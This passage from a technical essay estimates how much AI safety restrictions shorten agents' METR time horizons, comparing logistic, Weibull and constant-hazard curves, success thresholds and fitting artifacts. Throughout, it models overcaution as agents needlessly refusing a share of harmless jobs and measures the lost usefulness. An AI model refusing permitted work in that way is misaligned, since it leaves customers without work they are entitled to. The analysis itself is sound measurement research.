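Doubling times may also differ between thresholds. METR describes the 50 and 80 percent trends as very similar, but readers who commented on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80 percent horizon seemed to return to its earlier, slower growth after o3. If so, a restriction with a ratio of 0.72 at both thresholds would cause a longer delay for a customer who needs 80 percent reliability than for one who needs only 50 percent.

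### A price in compute

Instead of waiting, the developer could try to make up the loss by training a larger model or training for longer. Either would take more compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. To estimate how much more, the developer has to know how much general capability the lost horizon represents and how much compute it takes to gain that capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated both in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They treat a model's score on a benchmark as a logistic function of the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted this function to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks have many models in common, the fit can place two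 models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65.

For models with a METR horizon, Ho and colleagues found that

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The example agent's loss of 0.33 in the logarithm of its horizon therefore corresponds to 0.33/3.69, or 0.09 units of capability. To relate capability to compute, they used

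C = k ln F + b

where F is the training compute, b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data, and k is the gain in capability from each unit of ln F. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. To regain 0.09 units, the developer would have to raise ln F by 0.54, which means using 1.7 times as much compute. The three families had k values between 0.12 and 0.20, which would put the answer between 1.6 and 2.1 times.

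Better algorithms could also make up the loss. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. At the central rate, a developer with a fixed amount of compute would regain 0.09 units in about 3.6 months. The best models also benefited from growing compute, and their capability rose by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, recovering the same loss takes two months. An estimate of the delay in months is therefore incomplete without the amount of compute the developer can add while catching up.

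These figures are rough, partly because the formula linking capability to horizons doesn't fit individual models closely. It gives Claude Opus 4 a horizon of about 43 minutes, half of the 86 that METR measured on its original suite. That error is much larger than the 28 percent loss in the example. Also, the estimate of k comes from making models bigger, whereas many safety restrictions act during later reinforcement learning. Spending 1.7 times as much on pretraining may not restore a skill that later training weakened.

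A restriction can also shorten the horizon without changing the index. Many of the benchmarks behind the index consist of separate questions, and an agent that stops before risky actions has no reason to stop during a multiple-choice exam. The formula would then give a loss of 0.09 units that the benchmarks don't show. A developer can check by running both models on the benchmarks as well as on the long tasks. If their benchmark scores match, the developer can't use the index to estimate how much further training would restore the horizon, and would have to find out by experiment.

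### From months to money

A developer could not convert even a reliable estimate of the delay into money, because the value of a month depends on the competition. According to Ho and colleagues, the ten most capable models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other. GPT-5 was 0.14 units ahead of o3 and Grok 4, xAI's model, so it would still have led after losing 0.09 units. The same loss would have put o3 behind both Grok 4 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. In both cases the loss equals two months of progress at the frontier, but it might cost the developer far more in sales if the model drops in rank.

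The compute figure is also incomplete. If the original training run cost $100 million and cost rose in proportion to compute, using 1.7 times as much compute would add about $70 million. A larger model would also cost more to run on every job. A developer who waits for better algorithms avoids both costs but sells a weaker agent in the meantime.

To estimate lost sales, the developer needs the success curve and the mix of jobs that customers bring. The restricted model completes 45 percent of 12-hour jobs instead of 50 percent. If customers bring 1,000 such jobs a month and each success is worth $500, the restriction costs the developer $25,000 a month. If they bring 1,000 five-minute jobs worth $5 each, it costs about $50. Both estimates leave out the cost of failures, which the restriction may reduce. METR counts a run that stops to ask for permission and a run that deletes the customer's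 database as the same failure, but the second would cost the customer far more.

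## How the 50 and 80 percent thresholds change the cost

A restriction that lowers the logit of success equally at every task length shortens the 50 and 80 percent horizons by the same factor. Few real restrictions are likely to act so evenly. A model that refuses some harmless requests will probably do so on short jobs as well as long ones, while a model that may stop at any risky step is more likely to stop on a long job. Needless refusals shorten the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent horizon, and a risk of stopping that builds up over a job does the reverse. A developer who reports only one threshold can therefore understate the effect of either behavior by choosing the horizon it shortens less.

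### The threshold formula

On a logistic success curve, the logarithm of the horizon at success rate q is

ln H_q = ln h − logit(q)/β

Writing this once for the baseline model (marked 0) and once for the restricted model (marked 1), then subtracting, gives

ln(H_q0/H_q1) = ln(h0/h1) + logit(q)(1/β1 − 1/β0)

The left side is the logarithm of the loss factor, the number by which the restriction divides the horizon at threshold q. On the right, ln(h0/h1) is the value of that logarithm at 50 percent, and the rest is the effect of a change in slope at other thresholds. The slopes have no effect at 50 percent, where logit(q) is zero, but they can matter at 80 percent, where it is 1.39. The loss factor is the same at every threshold if the slopes are equal, and larger at 80 percent than at 50 if the restricted model has the shallower curve.

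Suppose a restriction leaves the example agent's 50 percent horizon at 12 hours but lowers its slope from 0.6 to 0.5. The 80 percent horizon falls from 71 minutes to 45, a loss of 37 percent that a developer looking only at the 50 percent horizon would miss. Even a drop in slope from 0.60 to 0.57 shortens the 80 percent horizon by 11 percent. The same proportional drop in an agent with a slope of 1 would shorten it by 7 percent, so the 80 percent horizon has become more sensitive to the slope as curves have become shallower.

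A developer who fits both models with one shared slope assumes that 1/β1 − 1/β0 is zero, and so will get the same ratio at both thresholds whatever the restriction did. The case for sharing a slope is still at least as good at 80 percent as at 50, because in Fithian's comparison the only measure on which separate slopes did better concerned the 50 percent threshold. Before sharing a slope, it makes sense to compare the two models' raw success rates on short tasks and on long ones, to see whether the drop in the logit is roughly constant.

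The 80 percent horizon also depends more on the choice of tasks. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use a related model in which the slope belongs to the task instead of the agent:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent has a 50 percent chance of success when b equals θ, whatever the value of a. For an 80 percent chance, b must be 1.39/a below θ. In their data, each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. The 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon on tasks with a discrimination of 1, and about a tenth on tasks with a discrimination of 0.5. An agent could therefore have the same 50 percent horizon on two test suites but an 80 percent horizon three times as long on one as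 on the other.

### Three kinds of harm

The formula shows that slopes matter but not why a restriction would change one. Starting from the harm itself helps explain why. The calculations below use the 12-hour agent and assume its success curve is known exactly. Curves fitted to a limited set of results can behave differently.

The simplest harm is a loss of ability that lowers the logit of the agent's success rate equally on tasks of every length. For example, the drop of 0.20 shortens both the agent's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons by 28 percent.

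Needless refusals, by contrast, shorten the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent horizon. Suppose the restricted model refuses 5 percent of tasks at random and otherwise performs as well as the baseline model. Its success rate is then 0.95 times the baseline model's at every task length. To succeed 80 percent of the time, it needs tasks on which the baseline model succeeds 84.2 percent of the time, because 0.95 × 0.842 = 0.80. This reduces the 80 percent horizon from 71 minutes to 44, a loss of 38 percent. To succeed half the time, it needs tasks on which the baseline model succeeds 52.6 percent of the time, which reduces the 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 10.1, a loss of 16 percent.

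The last kind of harm grows with task length. Suppose the restriction adds a 1 percent chance of failure for each hour the task would take a person, perhaps because the agent sometimes halts at a risky step. Its success rate on a task of t hours is then 0.99^t times the baseline model's. The 50 percent horizon falls by 27 percent, to 8.8 hours, while the 80 percent horizon falls by 9 percent, to 65 minutes.

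| Harm | 50% horizon | Loss | 80% horizon | Loss | Slope implied by the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 12 h | – | 71 min | – | 0.60 |
| Logit lower by 0.20 at every length | 8.6 h | 28% | 51 min | 28% | 0.60 |
| 5% of jobs refused at random | 10.1 h | 16% | 44 min | 38% | 0.53 |
| 20% of jobs refused at random | 5.1 h | 57% | None | Total | – |
| Extra 1% risk of failure per human hour | 8.8 h | 27% | 65 min | 9% | 0.66 |

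The order reverses because the thresholds leave different amounts of room for failure. An agent at its 50 percent horizon may fail 50 jobs in 100, and at its 80 percent horizon only 20. If the model refuses five jobs in every hundred, it has used a tenth of its allowance at 50 percent and a quarter at 80 percent. More generally, if a restriction ruins a share f of jobs, hitting those that would have succeeded and those that would have failed alike, then

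horizon ratio = (1 − f/(1 − q))^(1/β)

where f is the share ruined at the restricted model's own horizon for that threshold. The exponent makes the loss larger for agents with shallow curves.

With random refusals, the share of jobs the restriction ruins, f, is 5 percent at both horizons, so the 80 percent horizon shrinks more because its allowance is smaller. With a risk per hour, f rises with job length, from 1.1 percent over 65 minutes to 8.5 percent over 8.8 hours. The allowance at 50 percent is two and a half times the allowance at 80 percent, so the 50 percent horizon shrinks more whenever f is more than two and a half times as large for the longer jobs. Here f is nearly eight times as large, so the 50 percent horizon shrinks more.

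The same formula explains why the 80 percent horizon vanishes when the model refuses 20 percent of jobs. Refusals then account for all the failures that the 80 percent threshold allows, so the agent would have to succeed at every other job. Its success rate never reaches 80 percent, however short the task. The 80 percent horizon shrinks quickly before that point, falling to 23 minutes when the model refuses 10 percent of jobs and to 7 minutes when it refuses 15 percent. At 15 percent, the 50 percent horizon is still 6.6 hours.

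Comparing the two thresholds can roughly indicate what went wrong. A much larger loss in the 80 percent horizon suggests refusals and early mistakes on easy tasks. If the 50 percent horizon lost more, the problem is more likely to occur late in long runs. Roughly equal losses are harder to interpret, because both kinds of problem may be present and offset each other's effect on the comparison. For example, an agent that refuses 5 percent of jobs and has an extra 1 percent risk of failure per hour would lose 37 percent of its 50 percent horizon and 43 percent of its 80 percent horizon. In real data, this could easily be mistaken for a uniform loss of ability. Sorting the failed runs by cause would show the difference.

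### If failure comes at a constant rate

These figures depend on the logistic curve, and the logistic isn't the only reasonable choice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/H)

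H is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks completes 81 percent of two-hour tasks.

Ord expects this because a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. An hour-long task has the same chance of success as six ten-minute tasks in a row or sixty one-minute tasks in a row. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing two.

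The model has only one number to estimate, so it fixes the gap between thresholds. Setting p to 0.8 gives

H_80 = H · ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32H

and the 80 percent horizon is always a little under a third of the 50 percent one. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, it would be 3.9 hours instead of 71 minutes.

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that Ord borrows from, the failure rate per unit of time is the hazard. If the baseline model has a hazard r and the restriction adds s, then

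H_q = −ln q/(r + s)

and the horizon ratio is r/(r + s) at every threshold. A 12-hour half-life means a hazard of about 5.8 percent per hour. Adding 1 percent per hour shortens both horizons by 15 percent. On the logistic curve, the same addition cost 27 percent at one threshold and 9 percent at the other.

The two answers differ because a shallow logistic curve implies a hazard that falls as tasks get longer. For the agent with a slope of 0.6, the hazard is about 10 percent per hour at the 80 percent horizon and 2.5 percent per hour at the 50 percent horizon. An extra 1 percent per hour therefore raises the first figure by about a tenth and the second by about two fifths.

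### A hazard that declines

The Weibull model, another standard tool of survival analysis, allows the hazard to change. Its success curve is

p = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard declines as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The 80 percent horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50 percent horizon, or about 0.15 times when k is 0.6.

Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in early 2026 and found k below 1 for every AI model. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Most of the estimates were close to 0.6, and they changed little as models improved. Progress had come from a lower hazard throughout the task, which in this model lengthens the horizon by the same factor at every threshold. If a safety restriction undid some of that progress, it would shorten the horizon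 by the same factor at 50 and 80 percent. Refusals and added risks per hour would shorten it by different factors at the two thresholds because they change the shape of the curve.

The table applies these two harms to agents that all have a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent.

| Success curve | 80% horizon before the restriction | 5% refusals: loss at 50% / 80% | Extra 1% risk per hour: loss at 50% / 80% |
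|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 71 min | 16% / 38% | 27% / 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 109 min | 12% / 35% | 22% / 12% |
| Constant hazard | 232 min | 7% / 23% | 15% / 15% |

Refusals reduce the time horizon more at the 80 percent threshold than at the 50 percent threshold on all three curves. This result is less certain for a risk per hour, because it depends on the hazard declining.

The published gaps between thresholds count against a constant hazard, under which the 50 percent horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80 percent one. Ord compared this with the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes and 15 minutes, and judged a ratio of about four close enough given the noise. But METR's figures give 4.6 for o3, 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, and noise alone shouldn't put every model above 3.1. A Weibull curve can match these three ratios with k at about 0.74,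 0.67 and 0.5, and a logistic can match them with the slopes already given. These fits are only weak evidence for either curve, because each has an extra parameter that lets it fit almost any gap.

This is also somewhat circular, since METR derives both horizons from a logistic fit. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an excellent 50 percent horizon but an ordinary 80 percent one, so Ord expected its k to be unusually low. The Weibull fit gave it much the same k as other models, which puzzled Ord, who thought sparse data might be the reason. METR found that the Weibull predicted results from task families left out of the fit about as well as its usual logistic did. Ord reports that the logistic fits Hamilton's data slightly better but leans toward the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism.

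The hazard can fall along the curve even if agents don't become steadier as they work, because the curve compares short tasks with long ones, and some tasks may be riskier per hour than others. Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a half-life of 4 hours and half have a half-life of 48 hours, each with a constant hazard. The average success rate reaches 50 percent at 11 hours and 80 percent at 2.6 hours, a ratio of more than four, because the long tasks that the agent still completes are mostly of the safer type. Ord raised this possibility in the original essay. Mixing tasks also affects the measured cost. Adding a hazard of 1 percent per hour to every task in this suite shortens the 50 percent horizon by 19 percent and the 80 percent horizon by 11 percent, although for either type of task alone, both horizons would shrink by the same percentage.

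A wide gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons can come with better performance on very long tasks, so it isn't necessarily a defect. Ord puts k for the human professionals in METR's data at about 0.37, lower than for typical agents. A person with the same 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would have an 80 percent horizon of only 34 minutes, but would do better than the agent on jobs of several days. Ord suggests one possible explanation, which is that people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. If so, a restriction that stops an agent from undoing its own work could make the curve steeper, and success rates would fall on long tasks first.

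### Choosing a threshold

Which loss matters depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a success is worth v and a failure costs c, and the company gets one attempt. Delegating the job pays if pv is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c/(v + c)

A company breaks even on delegating a task to a model at a 50 percent success rate if a failure costs as much as a success is worth, and at 80 percent if a failure costs four times as much. The time horizon at the break-even rate is the length of the longest task worth delegating, so the loss that matters to the company is the drop in that horizon.

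For software with a good set of automatic tests, the relevant threshold is around 50 percent or lower, because the tests reveal a bad attempt in minutes and the agent can try again. If attempts are independent, three tries at 50 percent give an 87.5 percent chance of at least one success. Random refusals do little harm here. On 12-hour tasks, the model that refuses 5 percent of jobs needs an average of 2.1 attempts per success instead of 2, and a refusal uses very little computing time.

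Repeated attempts at a task are far from independent, though. In METR's data, Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs by one agent on one task were all successes or all failures, where independent runs would have given about 60 percent. GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon, so no number of attempts would have raised its success rate on tasks of that length much above two thirds. Similarly, if the restricted model refuses at random, a second try will usually work, but if it always refuses a certain kind of job, the customer loses that kind of job at every threshold. A developer can find out which is happening by running each task several times.

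The 80 percent horizon is more useful when a person has to check each result, when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or when a mistake does damage before anyone notices. Agents also tend to be worse at this kind of work. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has improved performance in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Horizons measured on automatically scored tasks may therefore be least informative for the customers who most need 80 percent reliability.

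A safety restriction can also change which threshold is appropriate. If an agent's average failure loses a company four times what a success earns, mainly because the agent sometimes destroys data, the company should give it only jobs within its 80 percent horizon of 71 minutes. A stop-and-ask rule that turns most of the destructive failures into harmless halts might reduce the average loss to what a success earns, which lowers the break-even success rate to 50 percent. Even if it needlessly refused 5 percent of jobs, the restricted agent could then take jobs of up to 10 hours. The rule would make the agent much more useful to the company, even though it shortens the 50 percent horizon by 16 percent and the 80 percent horizon by 38 percent.

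### Why not 99 percent

For some jobs, even an 80 percent success rate is far too low. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) points out that some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating, because failures are serious and hard to spot. By the break-even rule, 98 percent is the threshold when a failure loses 49 times what a success gains. It would be natural to report the capability loss at 99 percent for customers with such tasks.

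The curves disagree most at the extremes. On the logistic curve, the 12-hour agent has a 99 percent horizon of 20 seconds. A Weibull curve through the same 50 and 80 percent horizons gives 8 seconds, and a constant hazard with the same half-life gives 10 minutes. Ord cites a larger gap from Hamilton's fits, in which the Weibull's 99 percent horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's. The logistic and Weibull curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range, so results there can't show which is right.

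METR estimates that measuring the 99 percent horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 in its whole suite in early 2026. Even with 300 tasks, an agent with a 99 percent success rate would fail only about three. The tasks have to be diverse because the failures that matter come from unusual situations, which a narrow test might not include.

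The tasks also have to be almost free of errors. If 2 percent of them are broken or unfairly scored, no agent can score above 98 percent, and every agent's 99 percent horizon is zero. A restriction can have the same effect. If it causes one needless refusal in a hundred tasks, those refusals alone account for all the failures allowed at 99 percent, so that horizon falls to zero, although the 50 percent horizon shrinks by just 3 percent. A developer couldn't distinguish a slightly overcautious model from a slightly faulty test. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50 and 80 percent, but a trend across generations of models would not measure how a particular restriction affects rare failures. For work that needs 99 percent reliability, it makes more sense to run both models many times on the actual job and compare their failure rates.

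For everything else, the developer should publish both horizons for both models, with the slopes and the kind of curve. For the agent with 5 percent needless refusals, the developer would report that the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 10.1, the 80 percent horizon fell from 71 minutes to 44, and the slope implied by the two horizons fell from 0.60 to 0.53. A customer who can easily test work automatically can use the 50 percent comparison, and one who checks everything by hand can use the 80 percent comparison. If the developer fitted a shared slope, it should say so, because a shared slope forces both horizons to change by the same ratio. A count of refusals on short tasks would also be useful because it doesn't depend on any curve.

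## How the logistic fit can distort the estimated cost

A developer estimates an agent's true success curve by fitting a logistic curve to the agent's passes and failures. If a restriction changes only some of those results, the fitted curve can shift unexpectedly. In the worst case, the estimated 50 percent horizon gets longer even though the agent fails more often.

### Failures on easy tasks

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. A logistic curve predicts few such failures, because it rises quickly toward 100 percent as tasks get shorter. With a 12-hour horizon, the curve predicts about one failure in 370 attempts at one-minute tasks if the slope is 0.9, and about one in 53 if the slope is 0.6.

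METR gives an example in which the curve predicts 99.9 percent success on a group of easy tasks, but the agent succeeds on only 90 percent. With equal weights, this error lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.37 per task compared with a curve that correctly predicted 90 percent. Predicting 60 percent where the agent achieves 50 is an error of about the same size, but it lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.02 per task. The error on the easy tasks therefore counts about 18 times as much.

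The logistic fit reduces this large penalty with a shallower slope, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks and tends to raise it on long ones. Results on very long tasks would limit this flattening, but METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours. The 80 percent horizon therefore shrinks, while the 50 percent horizon of a strong agent can grow.

To measure the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, METR counted every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes as a success and fitted the curve again. This change could not lower the model's score on any task, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The new horizons imply a slope of just over 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the real results, so the model's unusually shallow curve came mostly from failures on these short tasks.

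METR's test suggests how the logistic fit could distort a study of safety training, although METR wasn't studying that. The edited results could stand for a baseline model, and the real ones for a restricted model that refuses a few short requests, perhaps because they mention passwords, but does equally well on everything longer. The restriction would then appear to lengthen the 50 percent horizon by a third, from 9 hours to 12, while cutting the 80 percent horizon almost in half. A developer who reported only the 50 percent figure would conclude that the restriction had made the agent more capable. If the restriction also did enough damage on long tasks to shorten the 50 percent horizon by a quarter, the two effects would roughly cancel, hiding a real loss.

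### A fit to two points

A logistic curve has two parameters, so results at two task lengths are enough to determine it. Let a be the logit of success on short tasks of length t, and b the logit of success on long tasks of length T. Then

β = (a − b)/(ln T − ln t)

ln h = ln T + b/β

Suppose a baseline model succeeds on 99 percent of one-minute tasks and 55 percent of eight-hour tasks. A restriction lowers its success rate on one-minute tasks to 94 percent but doesn't change its rate on eight-hour tasks. The table shows the horizons for the model with and without the restriction, and for a weaker pair that succeeds on 45 percent of eight-hour tasks.

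| Success at 1 minute | Success at 8 hours | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 0.71 | 10.6 h | 91 min |
| 94% | 55% | 0.41 | 13.0 h | 27 min |
| 99% | 45% | 0.78 | 6.2 h | 62 min |
| 94% | 45% | 0.48 | 5.3 h | 17 min |

In the stronger pair, five extra failures per hundred one-minute tasks lengthen the 50 percent horizon by 23 percent and shorten the 80 percent horizon by 70 percent. In the weaker pair, the same failures shorten both horizons.

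The second equation explains the difference. Failures on short tasks reduce a, which reduces β. If the agent succeeds more than half the time on the long tasks, b is positive, and dividing it by a smaller β pushes the horizon further beyond T. If it succeeds less than half the time, b is negative and the horizon falls further below T. With only two task lengths, failures on short tasks can therefore raise the estimated 50 percent horizon only if it lies beyond the longest tasks, where it is an extrapolation.

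The logistic fit also distorts the estimated effect of refusals that occur at every task length. On the true curve, needlessly refusing 5 percent of jobs shortens the example agent's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 10.1 hours and its 80 percent horizon from 71 minutes to 44 minutes. A logistic fitted to the restricted model's success rates at one minute and eight hours gives horizons of 11.0 hours and 21 minutes. This understates the loss at 50 percent by about half and nearly doubles the loss at 80 percent.

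A real suite has tasks of many lengths, and a curve with two parameters can't pass through all the results. Maximum likelihood requires only that two weighted sums match:

Σ w(S − p) = 0 and Σ w(S − p) ln t = 0

The first equation makes the curve's predicted number of successes match the observed total. The second multiplies each error by the logarithm of human time, so the lengths of the failed tasks also affect the fit. When an agent succeeds on fewer short tasks, the fit lowers its predictions for those tasks and may have to raise them for long tasks to satisfy both equations.

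For a small number of extra failures on tasks of length t, these equations imply that the 50 percent horizon rises if

(ln h − m)(m − ln t) > s²

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the logarithm of human time across the suite, with each task weighted by w·p(1 − p). This weighting emphasizes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The condition holds when the horizon lies well above the center of those tasks and the failures lie well below it.

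Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 30 hours. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the center is at about 2.6 hours, and extra failures on tasks shorter than about 20 minutes lengthen the 50 percent horizon. This effect can therefore occur in a larger suite when the horizon is near the long end, even if some tasks are longer than the horizon. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9, no task in the suite is short enough to have this effect. METR's results fit this pattern. Editing the short tasks substantially reduced the 50 percent horizon only for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR attributes to that model being closest to the edge of the suite.

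Failures on longer tasks can distort the fit too. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 critique, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long but had a 50 percent horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. That range contained just six tasks, most of them from hacking contests. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking because the skill is dangerous. If so, a safety decision about hacking shortened the measured horizon for software work in general.

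### Other curves

METR tried several fits that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. The simplest adds a reliability ceiling by multiplying the logistic by 0.995, so the predicted success rate cannot exceed 99.5 percent. METR based this loosely on research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. It also combined the ceiling with a model in which repeated runs of a task share a success probability that can differ from the curve's prediction, which makes several failures on one task less improbable under the model.

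A Cauchy curve approaches 100 percent much more slowly than a logistic. It replaces σ(x) with

1/2 + arctan(x)/π

At x = 6, the logistic predicts 99.8 percent success and the Cauchy curve 94.7 percent, so a few failures there would not be very surprising under the Cauchy curve. METR also fitted a Weibull curve.

Another approach keeps the logistic but minimizes the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. Predicting 99.9 percent when the observed rate is 90 percent then adds about as much error as predicting 60 percent when the observed rate is 50 percent. METR fitted both the logistic and the Cauchy curve this way.

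Non-parametric methods, such as a rolling average of success on tasks within a factor of two in length, don't assume a particular formula. With a rolling average, failures on one-minute tasks can't affect a horizon near 12 hours. But each point on the curve then depends on few tasks. When METR added random errors to the human times, one such method, local regression, sometimes produced a curve that never crossed 50 percent, so there was no horizon to report.

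For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50 percent horizon and 2 in the 80 percent horizon. Most alternative fits shortened the 50 percent horizon, by up to 35 percent, and many lengthened the 80 percent horizon, by up to 100 percent. For some of these horizons, METR published only values corrected for errors in human times, along with the size of the correction. Removing the correction gives approximate values for four of the fits.

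| Fit to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 70 min |
| Logistic, own slope, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 77 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 68 min |
| Logistic, slope shared by all models | 8.4 h | 96 min |

If a developer fitted a baseline model with its own slope and an identical copy with the shared slope, they would record a 30 percent loss at the 50 percent threshold and a 37 percent gain at the 80 percent threshold. Using the same method for both models avoids this error. Different methods may still give different horizon ratios, because a restriction may change the kind of results that one method is especially sensitive to.

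These disagreements matter less for the growth trend that made METR's chart famous. In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee notes that many different curves yield exponential growth in horizons. Another commenter, who used local regression, says that changing individual estimates by 75 to 150 percent barely affects a trend on a logarithmic scale. But errors that large would obscure the effect of a restriction that shortens the horizon by 28 percent, unless they were nearly equal for both models.

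Researchers who study human perception have the same problem, because a subject who loses concentration can miss an obvious stimulus. They handle it with a lapse rate, λ. Leaving out guesses, the success curve becomes

p = (1 − λ)σ(β(ln h − ln t))

METR's ceiling uses a fixed λ of 0.005 for every model. According to *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, estimating λ as part of the fit reduces the bias from isolated lapses. That study of how well people distinguish angles allowed values up to 0.1, partly because older subjects might be less attentive. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a vision study, allowed values only up to 0.01.

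If safety training added refusals on 5 percent of tasks, that rate would exceed both METR's ceiling and the vision study's limit, and the fit would still flatten the curve to account for most of the refusals. Estimating a separate lapse rate for each model, with a generous limit, makes more sense. The difference between the two rates is then an estimate of how often safety training causes failures unrelated to task length. This requires many short tasks, because a lapse rate and a shallow slope are hard to tell apart when there are few.

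### A shared slope

The shared slope has the most evidence of the alternatives. In tests by both METR and Fithian, it predicted omitted task families better than separate slopes did. METR started by pulling each model's slope toward the average of all models. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, so METR gave every model the same slope. The margin over some other methods was small, though, and local regression and most of the logistic fits with separate slopes also predicted well.

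Sharing a slope across models rules out the reversal. Once β is fixed, each model's fit only has to match its total number of successes. The horizon then depends only on the model's weighted average score, so a restricted model with a lower score always gets a shorter horizon. *How to game the METR plot* similarly reproduced METR's exponential trend using only each model's average accuracy, the task lengths and one fixed slope.

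If the fits before and after safety training share a slope, the horizon ratio is just the drop in average score expressed in different units. It is the same whether the lost successes were on one-minute tasks or eight-hour ones. A shared slope also forces the same ratio at every success threshold, so the fit cannot show whether a restriction shortens the 80 percent horizon by a larger factor than the 50 percent horizon.

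The stronger pair of models from the two-point example shows how much the estimated cost can depend on the choice of fit. Both models succeed on 55 percent of eight-hour tasks, but the restricted model succeeds on 94 percent of one-minute tasks and the other on 99 percent. The table compares four fits that weight both task lengths equally. The 95 percent ceiling is an assumption, because two results can't determine three parameters.

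| Fit | 50% horizon | Change | 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 10.6 h → 13.0 h | +23% | 91 min → 27 min | −70% |
| Cauchy, separate slopes | 8.3 h → 9.7 h | +18% | 6.3 h → 1.8 h | −71% |
| Logistic, separate slopes, 95% ceiling for restricted model | 10.6 h → 10.9 h | +3% | 91 min → 66 min | −27% |
| Logistic, shared slope | 14.2 h → 10.0 h | −30% | 55 min → 39 min | −30% |

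With a shared slope, the worse model correctly gets the shorter horizon. But the fit predicts that the baseline model succeeds on 57 percent of eight-hour tasks and the restricted model on 53 percent, although both succeed on 55 percent. Failures on one-minute tasks thus appear as a loss on eight-hour tasks. The Cauchy curve doesn't help either, because any curve with only a midpoint and a slope has to pass exactly through both results. Its lower sensitivity to failures on easy tasks would matter only in a fit to many tasks. More tasks between one minute and eight hours would probably also bring the four fits closer together.

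The argument against fitting separate slopes is that they are hard to measure. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted them to METR's public data. GPT-5 had a slope of 1.11 on the original task suite and 0.79 on the new one, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 1.00 to 0.80. A shift like GPT-5's would shorten the 80 percent horizon by 39 percent even if the 50 percent horizon stayed the same. The agents were the same on both suites, so the slope depends partly on the tasks. A baseline model and a restricted one attempt the same tasks, which should remove some of this variation, but a few unlucky failures on easy tasks could still give one of them a noticeably shallower curve.

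A shared slope gives good predictions on average across many different models that developers trained mainly to be capable. This shows that the natural differences in slope between such models are small or hard to measure, but not that a shared slope suits a comparison of one model with and without safety training. Teaching a model to refuse can add failures on tasks it could easily do, and so change its slope. The error from fitting both versions with the same slope would barely affect an average over 20 or more models.

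A shared slope is a sensible default unless the extra failures are concentrated on short tasks. In that case, a separate lapse rate describes the change better than either a shared slope or separate slopes. If there are too few tasks to tell these cases apart, the developer can still report a ratio from the shared slope, but only as a single figure for both thresholds.

### The regularization error

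Until March 3, 2026, METR's published horizons contained a mistake that also flattened the curves. Instead of maximizing the log-likelihood L, the software maximized

C·L − β²

with C set to 10. The second term is a form of regularization, which statisticians use to keep a fit from choosing extreme values. It penalizes steep slopes, and METR had no good reason to pull slopes toward zero. METR corrected the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the term in the formula but makes its effect negligible.

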